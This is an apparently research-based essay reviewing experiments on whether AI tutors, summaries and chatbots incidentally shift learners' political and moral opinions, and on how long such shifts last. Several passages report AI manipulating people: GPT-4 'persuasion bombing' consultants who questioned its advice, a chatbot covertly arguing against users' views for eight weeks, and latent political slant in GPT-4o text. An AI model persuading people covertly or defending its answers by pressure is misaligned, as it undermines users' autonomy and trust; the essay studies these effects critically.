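A tutor normally has no goal of changing the student's opinion and no fixed side to argue for. This should make a large difference if information drives persuasion, because a persuader can use all its facts to support one side, while a lesson divides them between sides. Suppose a lesson on rent control contains 18 claims against a cap and 12 for it. If opposing claims cancel out, the remaining six would move the student by 1.8 points, at 0.30 points each. Thirty claims against the cap would move her by 9 points. These numbers are only illustrative, because the 0.30 comes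 from chatbots that argued for one side, and opposing claims may not cancel out exactly.

A tutor without a fixed side could still defend one. MIT Sloan describes a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to recommend for investment. Nobody had asked GPT-4 to win an argument, but when the consultants questioned its answers, it often responded with what the researchers call "persuasion bombing". A student who asks whether the lesson on rent control left something out might get a longer defence of the original explanation instead of the tenants' side.

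## Experiments on attitudes after learning from AI

Most chatbots in the persuasion experiments had instructions to change people's minds. Far fewer researchers have let people learn from an AI that had no such instructions and then asked their opinions on a related contested question. The experiment that comes closest to measuring incidental belief change used two episodes of American history.

### History summaries by GPT-4o

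In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about two little-known events. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for five days. The other was the 1968 protests by the Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of student groups that wanted courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour. The protests led to the creation of ethnic studies departments.

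The researchers randomly assigned each person to read one of four versions. One came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the other three, all factually accurate. For the default version, the researchers told GPT-4o only to act as a "historian and teacher", so any slant was latent. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it a set of political opinions drawn from survey data and told it to write from that point of view, so the slant was prompted.

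After each summary, participants answered questions about present-day issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice causes. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events:

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
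| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

(The differences come from unrounded averages.) All three are statistically significant, and each event on its own gave similar results.

A scale from 1 to 5 spans four points, so the default effect of 0.10 is 2.5% of its length, or 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The student who went from 62 to 47 on the minimum wage moved six times as far. Shu and colleagues describe the 0.10 difference as a shift from a moderate stance to leaning towards a somewhat liberal one. This makes it sound larger than it is, because the two averages, 3.47 and 3.57, happen to fall on either side of 3.5. If the opinions follow a bell curve, the average reader of the default summaries was more liberal than about 56% of the Wikipedia readers.

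The default summaries had about half the effect of those GPT-4o deliberately wrote from a liberal point of view. The participants had come to read about a strike and a protest, and the default summaries weren't meant to change their politics. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Daniel Karell, the senior researcher, calls the effects "modest".

### How firm the default effect is

The liberal summaries moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21. The conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservatives. The default summaries had no significant effect on any group.

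The small size of the groups could explain this. If equal numbers of people read each version, the margin of error on the overall default effect is about ±0.09. For a third of those readers it grows to about ±0.16, so an effect of 0.10 would usually go undetected. But Shu and colleagues also ran Bayesian tests, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, and these moderately favoured no effect in all three groups. This is hard to reconcile with an overall effect, which should be close to the average of the effects within the groups. Bayesian tests can favour no effect when a real effect is small, or the people who read the default version may have been slightly more liberal from the start. The 2.5-point estimate is therefore tentative, and a second experiment could easily find a smaller effect.

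The comparison with Wikipedia is also a problem because everyone in the experiment read a summary before answering the questions. The gap of 0.10 could therefore come from a liberal slant in GPT-4o's text, a conservative slant in Wikipedia's, or a difference in which facts they include. The cause matters a great deal for the claim that latent slant changes opinions, though it hardly matters to a student choosing between the two sources.

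The experiment also covered only two events and one model, from 2024. In supplementary tests, GPT-4o tended to write liberal-leaning summaries of many similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans, even when it wasn't told to act as a historian. The slant was therefore not limited to Seattle, but those tests didn't measure the summaries' effect on readers. Newer models score better on tests of even-handedness, although those tests mostly don't involve history lessons.

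Finally, participants read a fixed text and could not ask questions. A student who asks a tutor "What did the employers say?" might get the other side of the story, or might get more text with the same slant.

The effects of the deliberately slanted summaries are better supported, because an experiment on web search found similar ones. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results pages on debated health issues. Some pages included an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Compared with people who saw no summary, those whose summary stressed benefits had more favourable attitudes (d = 0.25), and those whose summary stressed harms had less favourable ones (d = −0.27).

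Support for related public policies changed less. The summaries about harms lowered it (d = −0.23), but those about benefits made no significant difference (d = 0.04). This fits the idea that influence weakens on questions further from the text, though only half of the results show it. The summaries about benefits also changed attitudes more among people who, like most learners, knew little about the issue. The summaries about harms showed no such pattern for attitudes.

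### Readers remembered more from the AI summaries

The history summaries also worked well as teaching material. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested how many facts people recalled after reading them. In the first experiment, with 193 people, those who read ChatGPT's summary of the Seattle strike answered more questions correctly than those who read a blog post by experts. A second experiment compared AI summaries of both events with Wikipedia, and readers again recalled more from the AI summaries, whether or not they knew that an AI had written them. This experiment appears to have used the same participants as the study of opinions, since the events and the final sample size (1,912) match.

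Participants also recalled more when the summaries were slanted. A school that compared quiz scores would therefore prefer the slanted AI text to Wikipedia and would not see that it had also shifted opinions. Better recall does not explain the direction of the shift, because the liberal and conservative summaries both helped people remember facts but moved their opinions in opposite directions.

The advantage in recall may be partly an artefact of how the texts were written. In the first experiment, the researchers gave ChatGPT the test questions and answers and told it to include the information. They had taken the questions from the experts' post, so both texts contained the facts, but the experts had written theirs without seeing the questions.

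### Conversations without instructions to persuade

A tutor answers questions, so experiments in which people converse with an AI are closer to tutoring in that respect. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) is the early experiment that attracted the most attention. It recruited 935 registered US voters when Joe Biden and Donald Trump were the expected presidential candidates. Of these, 695 had five exchanges about the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo. The other 240 wrote down their own thoughts on political questions. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone.

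Before and after the experiment, participants divided 100% between Biden and Trump according to how far they leaned towards each. Among those who talked to a model, Biden's average share rose from 50.8% to 52.4%. His share rose from 8.1% to 10.6% among Trump supporters and from 50% to 54.2% among undecided voters. It stayed at 93.1% among Biden supporters, partly because many had already given him 100%. Compared with only writing down one's thoughts, talking to a model added between 1.5 and 2.3 percentage points to Biden's share, depending on the model.

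Potter and colleagues also report that Biden's lead among participants grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. This is the same small change counted differently. They treated anyone above 50% for a candidate as a voter for that candidate, so someone who moved from 50% to 51% for Biden was counted as a new Biden voter.

It is less clear that slant caused the change. Potter and colleagues used Claude 3 to rate the replies and found that all three models leaned towards Biden, Llama 3 the most and GPT-4 the least. GPT-4 nevertheless had the largest estimated effect, but the differences between the models' effects could easily be due to chance, so their order is weak evidence. Undecided voters moved further towards Biden when a model's replies favoured him more, as one would expect if slant mattered. Some Trump supporters reacted against replies they found one-sided, and others warmed to replies that seemed fair.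 Potter and colleagues say that further work is needed to find out which part of the conversation changed people's minds.

A newer experiment tested that more directly and found no effect. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported or opposed proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before answering, some participants chatted with a model about the proposal for three minutes. The model was told either to argue for one side or only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

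To test whether a model's latent slant changes minds, the researchers picked models for the natural chats whose survey answers on the topic had been especially conservative or liberal. People who talked to the conservative models did not give more conservative answers than people who talked to the liberal ones (the estimated effect was −0.2 percentage points). Instructing the models to argue for a side moved answers by a further 10.6 points.

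This result is more informative than most failures to find an effect. The odds ratio, which is 1 if the choice of model makes no difference, was 0.98, with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 1.17. A standard formula converts effect sizes into odds ratios:

ln(odds ratio) ≈ 1.81 × d

The default effect in the history experiment, d = 0.14, corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.29, which lies outside that interval. So if natural conversations about these policies had moved people as much as GPT-4o's history summaries seem to have done, Aldahoul and colleagues would probably have detected the effect. The interval does not rule out a smaller effect.

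Both experiments' results could be right. Most American adults have heard plenty about gun control, and few have heard of the Seattle General Strike, so a slanted account of the strike has less prior knowledge to compete with. The natural chats may also have contained little slant. Aldahoul and colleagues chose the models by asking them to pretend to be voters and answer "support" or "oppose", and a model that answers firmly in that role can still explain an issue fairly. They also took 883 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT and compared its original replies with those of five other models. A panel of AI judges rated between 64% and 81% of each model's replies as neutral, though the judges often disagreed with one another.

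The experiment also gave participants only two options, supporting or opposing a proposal, so it could detect switches between them but might miss smaller shifts in belief.

For conversations about well-known policies, Aldahoul and colleagues' result deserves more weight than Potter and colleagues' because Aldahoul and colleagues used models that leaned in each direction and could check whether people's views moved the same way. A lesson on an unfamiliar subject is probably more like the history experiment, which found some evidence of a latent effect, though that evidence is fragile.

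### Chatbots compared with search engines

A student without an AI tutor would probably look things up online, and that could change her opinions too. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, had 194 adults research a debated topic with either a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini or a search engine. The topics included whether students should wear school uniforms and whether bottled water should be banned. Participants rated their agreement on a seven-point scale before and after:

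| Change in attitude | Chatbot | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Stronger | 16.3% | 17.7% |
| Weaker | 12.2% | 11.5% |
| Switched sides | 5.1% | 3.1% |

The chatbot users spent longer on the task (eight minutes on average, versus five and a half), but their attitudes changed about as often. The gap in the last row is between five people and three. About a third of each group changed their answer, and some would probably have done so without any research.

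The researchers' categories for attitude change also make the results a poor test for slant. If the chatbot had pushed everyone towards school uniforms, people who already favoured uniforms would count as "stronger" and people who opposed them as "weaker" or "switched", and the percentages could still look much like those for the search engine. The average shift for or against uniforms would have shown the push.

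Other comparisons with search engines measured knowledge instead of attitudes. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, ran two survey experiments with nationally representative samples, one on US crime rates and one on vaccine safety. Participants used ChatGPT, used Google or had no help. ChatGPT users learned more than those without help and were confident in what they had learned, but they did not differ substantively from Google users in learning or confidence. They did understand the material better than Google users. Both subjects are politically charged, and learning that crime has fallen may well change someone's views on policing, but Taylor and Richey's six hypotheses concerned learning.

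Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, which reports trials with 2,858 people. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which describes the design in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Participants used a chatbot or a search engine to research two political issues, chosen at random from four, and rated their belief in true and false statements before and after. Belief in the true statements rose and belief in the false ones fell, and these changes were almost exactly the same size with either tool. This held even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive.

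These results are reassuring about accuracy but provide little evidence about slant, because an accurate but slanted lesson would also raise scores on this kind of test.

### Whether a change spreads to other beliefs

The AISI researchers asked people about all four issues, so they could also check whether researching one issue changed beliefs about the others. Beliefs changed mainly on the issues that people had researched. Two other experiments made a similar check, and both found that changes in belief spread little or not at all to other issues.

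The first is the defence spending experiment by Wise and colleagues. It was more like covert persuasion than a lesson, because the two value-framed chatbots had instructions to convince the user "persuasively" and to steer the conversation subtly. On an eight-point scale, people who talked to the chatbot that favoured more spending raised their preferred level by 0.18 on average, while those who talked to the neutral one lowered theirs by 0.25. People who talked to the chatbot that favoured cuts lowered theirs by 0.44, which was not significantly different from the change in the neutral group.

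Wise and colleagues also asked about spending on national security, crime prevention, public schools, science and technology, and environmental protection. Which chatbot people used made no significant difference to their answers on any of these. This is surprising for schools, since the chatbot that favoured cuts suggested moving money from defence to education. Apparently, people could accept an argument about one kind of spending without applying it to others.

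The same experiment also provides weaker evidence that people move away from a chatbot that challenges their values. Of 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favoured cuts, 12 ended up wanting more defence spending, compared with 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral chatbot. That difference could easily be chance. In addition, about a third of the people Wise and colleagues recruited dropped out or didn't complete the required six exchanges.

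Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, tested whether changes in belief spread beyond the material taught, using a setup much closer to tutoring. They asked 375 adults to rate 16 common myths about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brains, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Each person then explained why they believed the myth they had rated highest. A third of them discussed that myth for three rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which used their explanation to argue against it. Another third read a textbook-style passage on the same myth. The rest chatted with the model about cats and dogs, firefighters or their health care.

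The average rating of the chosen myth started at around 90. Immediately afterwards, it was 51 in the group that had discussed the myth with the AI, 61 in the group that had read the textbook passage and 86 in the group that had chatted about something else. After adjusting for starting ratings, the AI dialogue lowered belief by 37 points more than the unrelated chat and 10 points more than the textbook passage. Two months later, the difference between the dialogue and the textbook passage was no longer statistically reliable.

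Belief in the other 15 myths hardly changed. Their average rating fell by 2.3 points after the dialogue, 2.3 after the textbook passage and 1.9 after the unrelated chat, and the differences between the groups were not significant then or at the follow-ups. However, averaging across 15 myths could obscure an effect on a few related ones. If a conversation about the 10% myth had lowered belief in one closely related myth by 15 points and left the rest unchanged, the average would have fallen by only one point.

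An earlier experiment by Costello and colleagues, from which Corbett and Tangen took their method, did find that when an AI argued people out of one conspiracy theory, they also became less inclined to believe others. Corbett and Tangen suggest that conspiracy theories support one another, while psychology myths are unrelated errors that people pick up separately. For example, someone who stops believing that the moon landing was faked has less reason to think that governments hide everything, but learning that we use our whole brain gives her no reason to doubt that liars avoid eye contact.

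If that is right, how far a lesson's influence spreads depends on how the learner's beliefs are connected. For someone who has learned to think of the minimum wage and rent control as price controls, a slanted lesson on one might well affect their view of the other, though nobody has tested this. Corbett and Tangen's tutor was also instructed to correct mistaken beliefs about factual claims with clear answers, so the finding that its effect did not spread to other myths may not apply to political or moral opinions.

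The groups in their experiment did differ in one off-target belief, their trust in AI. Afterwards, people who had discussed their myth with the AI rated their trust 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who had read the textbook passage. For people who had chatted with the AI about pets, firefighters or health care, the gap was 0.49. People were assigned to groups at random, and neither conversation was meant to increase trust in AI, so talking to a chatbot seems to have increased it whatever the subject. This could matter for later lessons, because some of the slanted summaries in Xu and colleagues' experiment had larger effects on people who trusted AI more.

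Similarly, Potter and colleagues found that Trump supporters who had become less supportive of him tended to feel more favourable towards AI after the conversation, while the others tended to feel less favourable. It is unclear whether people liked the AI because it persuaded them or were persuaded because they liked it.

### Trials of real tutoring

AI tutoring has been tested in trials, but no published trial appears to have measured beliefs beyond the material taught after real tutoring over several turns, with children or adults. Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi report one trial of AI tutoring in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). In five UK secondary schools, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 got help with mathematics from written hints, human tutors or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. Human tutors checked every LearnLM message before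 a pupil saw it and approved 76.4% with at most a tiny change.

After tutoring from LearnLM, pupils got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after tutoring from a human alone. The 95% interval for this difference is −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points, so LearnLM's lead is likely but not certain. The supervising tutors reviewed LearnLM's 3,617 drafted messages and found five factual errors and nothing harmful. This was a fairly strict check of what LearnLM wrote, but it didn't measure what the pupils came to believe.

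Larger trials have also concentrated on learning. *One Click Away* reports a two-year experiment in 18 Tennessee middle schools, in which Khanmigo raised mathematics achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. In *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025) studied 2,440 secondary students. Offering students a chatbot tailored to the curriculum raised the share of modules they completed by 9.7 percentage points, while offering a generic chatbot lowered it by 5.0. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) studied 334 university students preparing for an exam.

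Mathematics is a sensible subject for testing a tutor because the answers are easy to mark, but it gives the tutor fewer chances than any other school subject to slant an explanation of a contested question. Even if researchers had asked the Tennessee pupils about politics, a null result would have been weak evidence about lessons in history or economics. Evidence about minors may be scarce partly because schools and parents might object to such questions. The closest case is the Swedish high-school students who deferred to a confident robot, and the researchers asked them only about electric circuits.

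None of the closest experiments therefore tested whether lessons with an AI tutor change beliefs that the tutor was not trying to change. Shu and colleagues measured political opinions that the text was not meant to change, but their participants only read. Corbett and Tangen's participants had a conversation with a tutor, but the tutor had instructions to refute the factual myths they discussed. Aldahoul and colleagues let the models behave naturally, but in three-minute chats about policies instead of lessons.

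| Study | Design | Sample | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | Read history summaries by GPT-4o or Wikipedia | 1,912 US adults | Opinions on related issues (1 to 5) | Compared with Wikipedia: default d = 0.14, liberal 0.28, conservative −0.13 |
| Karell and colleagues, second experiment | Read the same kinds of summaries | About 1,900 US adults | Recall of facts | Higher with AI summaries, slanted or not |
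| Xu and colleagues | Saw search results with or without a slanted AI summary | 2,004 people | Attitudes to health issues | d = 0.25 (benefits) and −0.27 (harms) |
| Potter and colleagues | Had five exchanges with a model, or wrote down thoughts | 935 US voters | Leaning towards Biden (0 to 100) | +1.5 to +2.3 points |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Had three-minute chats with natural or instructed models | 1,523 US adults | Support for or opposition to a policy | Natural: −0.2 points; instructions to argue added 10.6 |
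| Yu and colleagues | Researched a topic with a chatbot or search engine | 194 adults | Change in attitude | Switched sides: 5.1% with chatbot, 3.1% with search |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Researched political issues with a chatbot or search engine | 2,858 people | Belief in true and false statements | Similar gains in accuracy with both |
| Taylor and Richey | Used ChatGPT, Google or no help | Two national US samples | Learning about crime and vaccines | More than with no help, similar to Google |
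| Wise and colleagues | Talked to a persuading or neutral chatbot | 336 US adults | Preferred defence spending (1 to 8) and five other budgets | Chatbot for more spending: +0.43 compared with neutral; no significant effect on other budgets |
| Corbett and Tangen | Discussed a myth with AI, read about it, or had an unrelated chat | 375 adults | Belief in that myth and 15 others (0 to 100) | Discussed myth: −37 points compared with unrelated chat; others: no significant effect |
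| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | Received tutoring from supervised AI or a human, or written hints | 165 UK pupils aged 13 to 15 | Mathematics | +5.5 points on the next topic compared with human tutors (interval includes zero) |

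## Whether shifts last and add up over a course

GPT-4o's default history summaries moved readers' opinions by about 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. A shift that small would hardly matter if it disappeared within a week, but lasting shifts could add up over a course. If each of ten lessons moved a student's opinion by 0.1 in the same direction and nothing faded, her opinion would move by one point, a quarter of the scale's length.

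### The arithmetic of small shifts

Let s be the shift from one lesson and r the share of her accumulated shift that survives until the next lesson. Each new lesson adds s to whatever is left of the earlier ones, so after n lessons

total shift = s × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = s × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If nothing fades, r is 1 and the total is simply n × s.

Suppose each lesson moves the student by 0.1 and half of the accumulated shift fades between lessons, so r = 0.5. After the first lesson she is at 0.1. By the second lesson 0.05 of that is left, and the new 0.1 brings her to 0.15. The third brings her to 0.175. After ten lessons the total is 0.1 × (1 − 0.001) / 0.5, or just under 0.2. It can't go higher than 0.2, because at that point the amount that fades between lessons equals the 0.1 that the next lesson adds. After the course ends, the shift keeps halving, and two intervals later it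 is about 0.05.

| Share surviving until the next lesson (r) | After 1 lesson | After 10 lessons | After 40 lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing fades) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

A shift of 4.00 would move a student from one end of the scale to the other, which shows that the formula leaves something out. It assumes that every lesson addresses the same question, favors the same side and has as much effect as the first. But a second lesson on price ceilings mostly repeats the first one's arguments, and a student whose view has already shifted has less room to move further. Most courses also change topic every week or two. The formula therefore gives roughly an upper limit for a given s and r.

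### How much survives one conversation

The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI and elite debaters. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of the people the AI and the debaters had tried to persuade, a median of ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points out of 100 to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The 95% confidence interval is 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3% to 26% of the original effect. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

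In their 2025 experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later. If 40% of a shift lasts a month, about 80% would last from one weekly lesson to the next, so ten lessons that each shifted beliefs by 0.1 would add up to a shift of roughly 0.45.

These two results don't fit a constant rate of fading. If people kept 40% of the shift each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but the later experiment found 14%. Although the experiments used different models and issues, the gap is very large. More likely, most of a shift fades within weeks and a small part lasts much longer.

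If even a small part of each shift lasts, the total can grow considerably over many lessons. Suppose that 10% of each lesson's shift never fades, while the other 90% halves between lessons. After ten lessons the total is 0.1 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2) = 0.28, not much more than the 0.20 without a lasting part. After 40 lessons it is 0.58 and still rising. Over years of tutoring, the outcome would depend mostly on the part that lasts. An experiment with a follow-up of a week or a month can't separate that part from the part that is still fading.

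Smaller studies also find that some of the effect lasts. In *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, a GPT-3.5 chatbot argued for two controversial policies, legal markets in kidneys and free trade. It used utilitarian (about consequences), deontological (about duties and rights), emotional and narrative arguments. All four kinds shifted attitudes at first, and most of the changes were still there after a week. At seven weeks only the narrative arguments still had an effect, yet across all participants some change remained at eighteen weeks. This mismatch may arise because each kind of argument had too few participants to show a small effect by itself.

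The thesis also reports that people who vividly remembered the conversation had changed their attitudes more, but that remembering the argument accurately made no difference. If this also holds for students, the one learning about the minimum wage could forget the supply and demand diagram after the exam and still keep the opinion she formed while studying it.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people. Researchers instructed GPT-4 to strengthen or weaken each person's view on an issue such as housing or immigration, or to discuss something non-political. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that GPT-4 could make anyone more confident. A student could therefore keep the same position on raising the minimum wage but become less sure of it. If the same holds in lessons,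 a politically slanted tutor would mainly reduce the confidence of students who disagree with its slant, and do little to increase the confidence of those who already agree.

Shifts in moral judgement seem to last at least as well over two weeks, although the samples are tiny. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), 60 people talked to a model that favoured duty-based ethics and 64 to one that favoured judging acts by their consequences. Two weeks later, the first group had moved partway back but was still more duty-minded than at the start, while the second had not moved back significantly. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compares a persuading chatbot with a neutral one in about 50 people. The difference between their effects was slightly larger after two weeks than immediately after the conversations, but the later result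 was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), with two outliers removed.

In all of these experiments, the chatbot had instructions to change people's views. A shift that happens by accident during a lesson may fade faster, because the student has no reason to think about the issue again. But it may fade more slowly if she has to revise the same material for an exam.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

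Measuring how long one conversation lasts doesn't reveal what repeated ones do. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset with over 30,000 turns from repeated persuasive conversations with AI, came about partly because researchers so often measure attitude change at a single end point. The best evidence on repetition is a field experiment that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) describe in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

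- The covert group had a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever an economic policy came up naturally, it argued against the view that the person had held beforehand, without telling them that it was doing so.
- The comparison group had the same chatbot without this modification.
- The overt group had the unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

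Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a chatbot can quietly produce large changes in political opinion through everyday use. The covert chatbot was more likely to change minds than accidental slant would be, because it was trying to persuade and targeted each person's own view. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards. The overt conversation changed people's views on the policy and the survey detected it, so the small covert effect isn't due to fixed opinions or an insensitive survey question.

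The sample was also large enough to be informative. If the three groups were about the same size, the margin of error on the covert effect would be at most about ±0.09 standard deviations. A true effect of 0.2 would be well outside that range, and the 0.14 from GPT-4o's default history summaries would be slightly outside it.

The comparison favours the overt conversation in one respect, because it came at the end, while some of the covert arguments must have come weeks earlier. If covert shifts fade as fast as the others, part of the shift from the second week had gone by the eighth. But the same happens in any course, where a student's opinion after the final lesson reflects what is left of the effects of earlier lessons.

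### When the topic is assigned

To change someone's mind, a message has to reach them, and then they have to accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, take this distinction between receiving and accepting from the political scientist John Zaller. In a simple version,

average shift = share of people reached × average shift among those reached

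An average shift of 0.034 could mean that the chatbot discussed the policy with everyone and hardly changed their views. It could also mean that the policy came up with only one person in ten, and that those people shifted by 0.34, almost as much as after an overt conversation. Someone who mostly asks a chatbot for recipes and help with emails may not mention economic policy in eight weeks.

Only the first case would be reassuring about tutoring, because a course doesn't leave it to chance whether students ask about a topic. If minimum wages are on the syllabus, every student who does the work will ask about them, probably more than once. The share of students reached then approaches 100%, so the size of the effect depends almost entirely on acceptance.

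Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force their users into openly persuasive conversations. Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar argument about election campaigns in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. One campaign in the 2026 US midterms reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted by text message replied to its chatbot, whereas people in experiments have signed up to give a chatbot their attention. This difference is a good reason to discount the experiments for voters, but a much weaker one for students, who have also signed up to pay attention. The conversations in the contest with the debaters lasted a median of 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues consider that kind of sustained engagement hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, but a student could easily spend that long with a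 tutor on one homework problem.

None of this makes a large effect likely, since a tutor normally has no side to argue for. Aldahoul and colleagues studied three-minute chats in which everyone discussed an assigned policy, and they found that the models' latent slant made no detectable difference. Those chats were not repeated, and the eight-week experiment did not assign topics, so neither tested the combination of assigned topics and repetition that a course has.

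### New politics textbooks in China

Evidence on assigned topics over years has to come from teaching by people and books. Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced a new high school curriculum with politics textbooks explicitly intended to shape students' views. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used the rollout to measure whether the textbooks had the intended effect.

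Provinces switched in different years, and only for students who were just entering high school. Two students from the same province who started a year apart could therefore spend three years with entirely different books. Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had entered high school between 2006 and 2009, and fitted this model to their answers:

attitude = cohort average + province average + β × (1 if the student had the new books, otherwise 0) + individual variation

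The effect of the new books is β. For example, trust in officials might rise from 3.0 to 3.3 between two neighbouring year groups in a province that switched, and from 3.1 to 3.2 between the same year groups in a province that didn't. The 0.1 rise in the second province is a general difference between the year groups, and the remaining 0.2 in the first province is the estimated effect of the books. A province that was always more trusting doesn't distort this estimate, and neither does a change that affects the whole country.

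Students who had the new books trusted government officials more, thought bribery was less common, saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of unrestrained markets. The significant effects were about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Cantoni and colleagues calculated persuasion rates, meaning the share of students without the intended view who would come to hold it because of the books. The median was 8%, so if 50 out of 100 students would not otherwise have held a view, the books would persuade four of them.

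The new books did not significantly change students' sense of national identity. Attitudes to protecting the environment moved slightly, but not significantly, away from what the government wanted. Students with the new books were less likely to have invested in stocks or bonds, but were about as politically active as other students.

The effects also lasted. The survey took place in 2013, one to four years after the students had left school, and the effects were not confined to those who had left most recently. That interval is much longer than in any follow-up of conversations with AI.

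Students might have given the answers they thought were correct, as in an exam, so Cantoni and colleagues asked for opinions in ways that no exam had. Answers about trust ranged over the whole scale. The textbooks also left trust in banks, foreign investors and other non-government bodies unchanged, so students had not simply become more trusting or more inclined to give positive answers. A bigger worry is that only 18.6% of the students contacted online responded. When a team later recruited 347 non-respondents in the dormitories, the estimated effects were in the same direction on 8 of 12 measures. The effects could also be larger at Peking University than elsewhere because its students had learned their textbooks well enough to get in, or smaller because they have a reputation for being liberal and critical.

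The government wanted these belief changes and politics was the subject of the lessons, so the changes were not incidental. The students knew that the Communist Party had influenced their textbooks, and many could find other views online. The textbooks still changed their beliefs, even though they had more reason to be wary than most people have with a homework tutor.

Three years of lessons left a shift of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, about as much as the default history summaries produced in one sitting (d = 0.14). If each lesson had added 0.01 standard deviations and nothing had faded, 100 lessons would have produced a shift of 1.0. Either the individual lessons did very little or most of their effect faded. The comparison is rough because the old textbooks were also the government's, and Cantoni and colleagues could measure only the difference between the two versions. The new textbook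 might have had a larger effect compared with a neutral one.

### Do economics courses change students' values?

An economics course is a better comparison for incidental change. It teaches how markets work, but researchers have long debated whether it also makes students more selfish. Comparing economics students with others at a single point in time can't settle this, because people who already think in terms of self-interest may be more likely to choose the subject. A controlled study has to follow economics students over time and compare their change with that of students on another course.

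For *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan asked students at Cornell University, at the start and end of a term, what they and other people would do in situations that tested their honesty, such as finding a lost envelope of cash with the owner's address on it. Students in a microeconomics class whose lecturer specialised in game theory grew more cynical over the term than students in an astronomy class did. The change was weaker in another microeconomics class, whose lecturer worked on economic development. This difference suggests that emphasis matters as well as subject, which is the general concern about slanted explanations.

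A newer study, *Does Studying Economics Make You Selfish?* (2024), by Daniele Girardi, Sai Madhurika Mamunuru and colleagues, followed students in four different intermediate microeconomics courses. It measured selfishness with experimental games and asked students about policy. Whatever their content, the courses had no discernible effect on how selfish students were or how selfish they expected others to be. They also had little effect on students' policy opinions.

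The newer result deserves more weight because it is based on more courses and on choices in games as well as answers to hypothetical questions. Some students' opinions may still have changed, since a student who becomes warmer towards markets and another who becomes cooler cancel out in an average. But if months of economics with a human lecturer usually leave students' values roughly unchanged, there is no obvious reason to expect an AI tutor teaching the same syllabus to change them much.

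### Years of AI tutoring

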